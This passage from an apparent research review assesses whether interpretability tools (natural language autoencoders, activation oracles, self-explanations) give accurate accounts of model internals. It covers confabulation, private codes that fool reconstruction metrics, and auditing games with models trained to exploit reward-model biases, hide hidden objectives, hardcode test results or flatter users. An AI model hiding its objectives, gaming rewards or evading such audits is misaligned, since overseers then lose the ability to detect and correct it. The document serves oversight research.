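FVE is higher when the text helps the reconstructor tell one activation from another, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cat" whenever the input was about dogs and "dog" whenever it was about cats, and the reconstructor learned to swap the words back. FVE would not change, but every human reader would be misinformed. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that any consistent relabelling of the texts leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, as long as the reconstructor undoes it. Even a very high FVE therefore cannot guarantee that a reader will learn the right thing. The proof shows only that misleading text can score well. In NLAs that start from ordinary English, high FVE and accurate text could still occur together.

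Private codes of this kind have appeared in small experiments. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained NLAs on stories and market scenes built from templates, so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separate reconstructor that had not trained with the same verbalizer got little from the false wording but could still use the true claims, which suggests that the original pair had developed a private code.

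Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their much larger NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor does not depend on exact wording or order, but it is little evidence that the explanations are true, because these changes would leave a false claim false.

False claims are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 into separate claims and check each against the input text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

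They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They advise reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs. This is sensible, but a claim that appears at all ten positions has not been independently confirmed ten times, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbalizer, which can repeat a mistake, describes them all.

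Deleting true claims from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use as a test of whether any single claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's plans or suspicions are wrong more or less often.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found even higher rates of unsupported claims in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, with between 76% and 93% of claims not supported by the source text. The explanations were still informative, since another language model given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some unsupported claims may also be correct, because the text so far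 might not support a true statement about what the model is about to write.

The effect of training on confabulation is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat while their Claude NLAs trained. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. Neither result supports treating a rise in FVE as a sign that the text has become more truthful.

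### Starting from false summaries

Denamganaï cites an experiment that shows how untrue an explanation can be and still score well. In summer 2026, researchers used Anthropic's code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They varied only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. With normal summaries, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

In the mildest variant, every summary ended with the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The researchers then asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries, for example through metaphors about its merchants. These mentions fell to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200, probably because explanations have a limited length and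 mentions of Carthage take up space without helping the reconstructor.

The most important variant used summaries that Claude was told to make entirely false. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal one. By the end of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.68 and 0.70. But when Claude Opus 4.8 compared the variant's claims with the input texts, it judged 99.3% of them "implausible", here meaning untrue of the text. Training had raised the share of true claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%, while in the normal NLA it had reduced that share from 21% to 7.6%.

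The researchers suggest two possible reasons. One is that a few true statements are enough to reconstruct the activation. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the last word matters most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that Claude may tend to tell similar lies about similar texts, which would let the reconstructor learn which lie goes with which kind of text.

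Dingeto's audit of the NLA that Anthropic released for the same model fits the first explanation. Dingeto replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the method also missed most cases in which the activation was known to contain a topic.

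Another researcher's test seems to conflict with this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation reduced FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topics and style reduced it by only 0.07. The two results are compatible, because this test changed many details at once, and names also convey a theme. Replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment" changes the subject from maps to money. The wrong king's name can still help the reconstructor identify the right dynasty, which would explain why so many false names remain after training.

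The false-summary experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup. Even its normal NLA made far fewer true claims than the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, despite having a higher FVE (0.70 against 0.61). The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often a large NLA confabulates. But two NLAs with nearly the same FVE differed tenfold in how often their claims were true, which is strong evidence that FVE can't be used to measure confabulation.

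### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A text with no factual errors about the input might still explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between saying which state a model is in and saying what that state does. They imagine an NLA whose text says that an activation fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change FVE. If the replacement did change FVE, it would only be because the new words led the reconstructor to a different activation, not because the claim was false.

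They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers hypothesized that the model first represents Texas and then answers Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. A wrong hypothesis about the feature's role would probably have failed this test.

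NLAs allow similar tests. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA explanation at the line break already mentions rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits in the explanation to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the prompt offered the model a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

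Šekrst and Geld accept these results but argue, rightly it seems, that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They also point out that the added signal carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to a new instruction. The second test therefore shows that the activation affects the choice of number, but not that it contains a belief about rewards. The result was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

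Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from the text. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true statement and several false alternatives that differed in one or two claims, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". Another model then tried to pick the true one. Scores were scaled so that 0% matches a baseline with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect result. The model scored 92% to 100% when it had the full conversation, but 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when it had only the NLA's explanation. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

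A reader who has the conversation can answer such questions without an NLA, so Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations showed when a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The conversation doesn't reveal this, but running the model again without the hint does. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. When an NLA's explanation leaves something out, that is therefore poor evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

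*Taboo* models are trained to give hints about a word without ever saying it, so an NLA can't find the word by copying the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs for four ordinary models to twelve Taboo variants of those models. The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and gave the difference to an NLA, which recovered the word for most of the models. The verbalizer might sometimes have guessed the word from the hints, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the view that NLAs only paraphrase the input.

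Šekrst and Geld would keep NLAs as a source of hypotheses, under three conditions. Researchers should test a sample of the claims about what activations do by intervening on the model. They should report those claims separately from the ones that only identify the activation. For high-stakes uses, they should also publish the error rate on checkable claims and assume that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often. The last condition is a reasonable precaution, but the two error rates may be unrelated. The first condition is also limited, because interventions are least conclusive for claims about hidden goals or unspoken suspicions, and auditors use NLAs mainly to find these.

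### Repairing the reward

The most direct repair is to reward true statements. The researcher who replaced names and numbers trained an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B and found that about 90% of its specific claims had no support in the text. The researcher then added a reward term for the share of names, numbers and similar details in the explanation that also occur in the input. Over 800 more training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. Language-model judges preferred the new explanations in 84% of comparisons. This preference is more persuasive than the rise in the share, because training directly rewarded the share. The check only looks for exact matches, so a verbalizer could satisfy it by using a name from the input in a false sentence. It also can't reward true claims about the model's processing.

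Flow-NLA, the fix that Lek and colleagues propose, changes the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbalizer gets no credit. More generally, when activations and guesses have length 1, the lowest possible expected squared error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. The verbalizer therefore gets no credit for information that leaves μ unchanged.

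In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up". The verbalizer's reward is the sum of the reconstructor's performance across many noise levels.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard training | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
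|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Classification accuracy measures how well another model can work out properties of the input, such as its topic or tense, from the explanation. This accuracy hardly changed. Unsupported claims became less common for all three models, though most claims still lacked support. Explanations also became slightly less useful for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer a request or refuse it. Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the training runs may account for part of the improvement.

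Dingeto changes the model under study rather than the NLA. During training, simple classifiers read chosen content from one of the model's layers, and the model learns to keep that content easy to read. In the template stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small real language model, where 44% of the words that the NLA listed as being in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without the change. Keeping 64 chosen words easy to read reduced the model's ability to predict text by an amount too small to distinguish from zero, but the reduction was substantial for 512 words.

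The classifiers were more reliable than the prose. On Pythia, a newly trained classifier scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the unaltered model. It still worked when an adversary chose false claims that kept the reconstruction score high. This method is promising, but it can only check claims about content that developers choose in advance and build into training. It also doesn't show that the model uses that content. When Dingeto replaced the activations at that layer, Pythia's behaviour hardly changed.

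### Asking how confident an answer is

If false claims are unavoidable, it would help to know which ones to doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studies this for activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The oracles had to name the secret word that a model hints at without saying it. There were 20 possible words, and each method was tested on 6,000 samples from each of four oracles.

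| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 40–53% |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 67–91% |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 64–81% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 72–89% |
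| Scoring all 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 92–96% |

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence was useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B stated 100% confidence almost every time but was right in 22% of cases. Agreement among repeated answers was a much better guide to whether an answer was right, and Torrielli and colleagues could improve its calibration by using just five known secret words to adjust how random the sampling was.

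Scoring every candidate worked best and also made the answers more accurate, because the oracle could no longer return a generic word such as "secret" or "password". But this method requires a list that contains the right answer. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has neither such a list nor known examples for adjusting the sampling. Agreement can still help the auditor decide which answers to investigate first, but an 80% agreement rate does not imply an 80% chance of being right.

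## Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour

Anyone who can run a model can change its prompt and see how it responds. This makes it possible to test an explanation without already knowing the correct one, which is useful because an auditor can't look up an ordinary model's hidden goals. If the explanation is good, someone who has read it should predict the model's response to the changed prompt better than someone who hasn't.

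Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to explanations that models write in ordinary language. They measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people predict the model's output when the input is altered. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too. It gave the opposite answer, so the explanation gave readers a false idea of the model even though it was coherent and factually correct.

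### From a prediction to a score

To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. People then read the explanation and decided what answer, if any, it implied for each question. Precision is the share of these implied answers that matched the answers of the model being explained. For example, if an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

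An explanation could get high precision by applying only to near-copies of the original question. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions whose answers the explanation implies. "Humans do not eat meat" implies answers to more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general, whether or not it is true of the model.

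One test of the score was to make a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can detect very bad explanations, but it is less clear whether it can separate two fairly good ones. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's own explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%. Explanations written before the answer were no better than those written afterwards.

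Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01). Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain this result. Training a model to write explanations that people like is therefore unlikely to make the explanations more useful for predicting its behaviour.

A precision of 80% sounds good, but an observer might do just as well without the explanation. If a model is usually right, anyone who knows the right answers can usually predict it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by asking for two predictions. The observer first gets the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and then gets the same information plus the explanation. The explanation's uplift is

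uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If observers are right 80% of the time with the explanation and 78% without it, the uplift is two percentage points. The uplift can be negative if the explanation misleads them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the same two phases with both people and language models as observers.

### CHIVE

The randomNum error came from CHIVE, which Karvonen and colleagues built to apply this test to behaviour that nobody had planted. They started with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30% of the time, and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect it.

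Opus then tried to find the cause by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, another model checked 30 new responses with the same question. A judge discarded investigations whose experiments did not support the explanation well. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

Each investigation supplied up to four claims of the form "this edit will change the rate of this behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and excluded the cases in between. This gap makes it less likely that sampling noise will cause a claim to be mislabelled. If a behaviour's true rate is 50%, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard deviation of about 13 points even when nothing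 has changed. The false claims are not easy to spot, since each is about a possible cause that Opus had thought worth testing.

Filtering out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not recur left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. It did this both with the transcript alone and with the transcript plus up to five uses of one of three tools: an activation oracle, an NLA, or an SAE with labelled features.

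The table shows the results for Gemma with three predictors. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information given to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
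| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools gave any uplift, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with Opus as the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool uses and the amount of text each use covered, restored all the claims they had filtered out, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but none of these changes helped. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so unfamiliarity with the tools is unlikely to explain the result.

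The result doesn't seem to be due to a strong baseline leaving less room for improvement. In a further test on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, the tools didn't help even on the claims that the transcript-only predictor had been unsure about.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictions. In one case, Gemma had misread a fragment of machine-recovered code as a trick for preventing compiler optimisation. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would make the same mistake if the fragment appeared without the surrounding code. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association. With the NLA, the predictor raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did make the same mistake.

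In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer because it identified where the name appeared in the prompt.

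Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lack of uplift to the tool outputs almost never connecting the feature of the prompt that mattered to the resulting behaviour, even though the outputs nearly always mentioned both. The researchers had a language model check the NLA descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The descriptions that the predictor had requested stated the causal connection for only three of these claims (0.6%). Checking the descriptions at every position in the text raised this to only 1.2%, so the low rate was not simply due to which positions the predictor chose.

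Weaker clues were more common. NLA descriptions contained some support for the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But nearly all this information was already in the transcript, and adding it to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by 0.001.

The NLA also made the predictor more likely to predict no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. When a description did not mention a cause, the predictor probably treated that as evidence against the cause. Denamganaï's experiment with hints shows why this inference is a mistake.

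It is not clear whether better tools would fix this. An activation records what a model is representing at one point in one text, whereas a claim about an edit concerns what would happen with a different text. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain the answer, and that finding it may require the model's weights or circuits. They also suggest that activations may contain the answer but current tools don't extract it, in which case training the tools on CHIVE's data might help.

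### Auditing games

Researchers have had more success with these tools in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and investigators try to find it. The standard example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The target is a version of Claude trained on fabricated research papers about 52 biases shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because, according to the fabricated papers, reward models give such recipes higher scores.

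Three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helps, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Researchers therefore turned to AI agents as investigators, since they can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent solved the game in 13% of runs. Combining findings from many parallel runs raised this to 42%, mainly because single agents tended to fixate on an early idea. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning.

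The search engine makes this game easier than many real audits, where the documents behind a flaw may be rare or may not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the game without access to training data. Agents had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting documented errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's announcement, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 13%, which came from a different agent with different tools.

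This is a real improvement, but several choices favoured the NLA. It was applied to the layer where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias, and explanations from an NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the flawed model, so it may have repeated what it had learned from the fabricated papers instead of reading it from the activations. That would matter little to an auditor who only wants to find the flaw, but it would make the result weaker evidence that NLAs describe activations accurately.

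The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours they had already noticed to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number they found. It did not help agents that could search only the corpus containing the fabricated papers, because searching for "reward model" quickly led them to the answer.

Testing a tool on a single flawed model can't show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models, each by training a Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and succeeded if any of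 its ten final guesses was right.

With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools did not use the model's internals. One of them had another language model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools reduced success by about four points.

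Karvonen and colleagues cite AuditBench among the games in which interpretability tools provide clear uplift. This seems to overstate AuditBench's results, although it is true of some targets. For example, when some models were trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 of 16 with an SAE and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But two tools that only sampled varied responses from the model each reached 15 of 16.

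Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator succeed. For a model trained to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Tools can also distract the investigator. Steering a target towards honesty made it confess to faults it did not have, and the success rate across all targets fell to 22.3%. Testing a tool on its own can therefore overestimate how much it will help an investigator.

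### Why the results differ

CHIVE and the auditing games test different abilities in a tool. In an auditing game, the flaw comes from narrow training, which often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. A simple strategy is to look for concepts that the tool reports but the prompt doesn't contain, and this works well for the secret words of Taboo models. In CHIVE, the cause of the behaviour is usually in the prompt already, as with the parameter names in randomNum, so a tool that reports "max" gives the predictor no new information.

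The AuditBench results partly support this account, since tools that read activations helped most with models trained on documents about their own behaviour. Writing CHIVE-style claims about AuditBench's models would test it directly. If the tools gave uplift on those models but not on ordinary ones, the likely reason would be that the behaviours were planted.

The games also reward finding a hypothesis, whereas CHIVE supplies one and tests whether investigators can tell if it is true. Researchers often defend unreliable tools as a source of ideas to check by other means. To test whether such ideas are hard to find, Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including replies in Russian to a prompt in English. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for possible explanations. The cause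 found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour and both models.

That is a useful check on claims about NLAs, but it covers only four behaviours, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. It also applies only when someone has noticed a behaviour and wants to explain it. An auditor who doesn't yet know that a model is biased against AI regulation has nothing to describe. Tools for finding ideas are more valuable in that situation, which CHIVE does not test.

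CHIVE also differs from the games in that its predictor can only read activations. Changing the prompt would amount to running the experiment whose result it has to predict, and changing the activations would be close to that. Investigators in the games can benefit from a tool that is often wrong, because they can follow up its leads by questioning the target. CHIVE's predictor can't do this, so false leads carry over into its prediction.

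The read-only rule excludes the methods that give the best evidence about causes, including patching and ablation. CHIVE's result is therefore not evidence about circuits. It is also unclear how well anyone could do under this rule, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

If the assistant addresses the wrong person in an email, the email developers can edit the email, rerun the prompt and count the errors, which is more reliable than asking an NLA. Some questions can't be settled by an edit, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did. CHIVE gives no reason to trust an activation-reading tool's account of causes in those cases.

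### Planted hints and models' own explanations

Researchers can check models' own explanations in the same way. They often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and run the model with and without it. An accurate explanation should mention the hint if it changed the answer, and should not give it as the reason if the answer stayed the same.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to pass this test. A second model read a chain of thought and predicted the answer without the hint. When the prediction was wrong, the model under training rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence accurately, and was then trained on the successful rewrites. The training penalised misreporting the hint's influence, but not following the hint.

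In one example, a user described eating her husband's last doughnut, asked whether this was wrong, and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave reasons that did not mention her opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view, and then gave the same answer as before. The answer was still as sycophantic, but a reader could now tell why the model gave it.

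Hase and Potts scored the hint tests with the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detected a hint's influence when there was one, and how often it correctly found none. A simulator that always gave the same answer would therefore score zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential hints that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms.

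They then replaced the hints with more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, or about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. The gain was about 2 points of ordinary accuracy, which is a different scale from the earlier figure, so the ratio between the two means little. The gain is still small, and part of it arose because the model became easier to predict, not because its reasoning improved. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's original answer also improved. On the other two, the uplift from the reasoning itself rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points and from 1.5 to 3 points.

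The score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as those marking it as incorrect. Training on hints did not carry over to general changes, or vice versa. A model may therefore learn to report one kind of influence without becoming more open about its reasoning in general.

Ordinary prompts contain influences that nobody would think to plant. Karvonen and colleagues found that list order was one when they asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. Its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason for choosing it.

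A different approach is to compare a self-explanation with the model's activations. Bhan and colleagues asked two small Gemma models questions with a hidden middle step, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. They counted an explanation as faithful if the middle step it gave, here Ingmar Bergman, also appeared in text decoded from the model's early layers. Explanations gave the correct middle step in 53% to 62% of cases but were faithful in only about 23%. The low faithfulness rate may be due as much to the decoding as to the explanations, because the decoded text contained the correct middle step only 18% to 22% of the time. They also acknowledge that they may have examined too small a part of the network.

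### Training on natural behaviour

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 claims each about their own behaviour. Each model read one of its own conversations and answered yes or no to whether a certain edit would change what it had done. Both models improved greatly on new claims and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript.

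They also improved on planted hints, which this training had not targeted. The table shows how often each model said that removing a hint would change its answer. In one test the hint was the user's opinion about a personal dispute, and in the other it was a cue in an exam question. A perfect model would score 100% in the columns where the hint mattered and 0% in the others.

| Model | Opinion mattered | Opinion did not matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue did not matter |
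|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |

Before training, the smaller model nearly always answered yes and the larger one nearly always answered no, so neither was very useful. After training, the smaller model was good at recognising the effect of a user's opinion but still gave many false alarms on exam questions. The larger model rarely gave false alarms but still missed most of the influential hints. This is broader transfer than Hase and Potts achieved, but the task was also easier, because the model had to judge an edit that someone else had proposed rather than mention the right influence in its chain of thought without being asked.

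Training models to write full explanations was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On CHIVE's own claims, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, who would have done better with the transcript alone. The models had learned to describe specific experiments confidently, but often got the results wrong. An explanation's uplift therefore depends on the observer, and a test with a weak observer can make a misleading explanation look useful.

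Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model's access to its own internal state helps it predict its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Earlier researchers did find that the same two models had an advantage in predicting themselves on planted hints, so the question remains open. For now, there is little reason to prefer a model's predictions about itself to those of another model trained on the same evidence.

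## Testing whether an explanation accounts for a number: proofs and bits of surprise

In CHIVE, a predictor without interpretability tools did as well as one with them, presumably because it could use the transcript and what it already knew about language models. A calculation that starts from a model's weights can't use such knowledge. If an explanation accounts for a model's 95% accuracy, someone should be able to use it to derive a figure close to 95% without running the model on test questions.

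### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, or a higher guaranteed accuracy from a proof of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this as a way to evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

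Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of a small transformer, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The copies were right 99.92% of the time on average. According to the explanation, the model's single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 32 gets about 12 times as much weight as 30.

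A proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

A shorter proof splits the model into the part that decides where to attend, the part that copies, and a direct path from the last number to the output. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model of this kind is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 34 million operations and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation, including that a number's weight depends almost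 entirely on its size. One of these takes about 2 million operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%.

The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, except that a proof in effect replaces the unexplained parts of the model with the values that would reduce accuracy most.

This makes the guarantee a test of the explanation. For example, among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be higher for those of the 151 copies where the claim that weight depends only on size was closer to the truth. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, how close the claim was to the truth accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

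The evidence that understanding shortens proofs is weaker. Most of the saving came from the first step, which uses only a little of the explanation, and the proofs that used more of it all took roughly 2 to 4 million operations. The guarantee also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. One algebraic trick, which separates a quantity's average from its variation before allowing for the worst case, raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length. A low guarantee can therefore result from a clumsy proof as well as a poor explanation. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

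### Assuming independence instead of the worst

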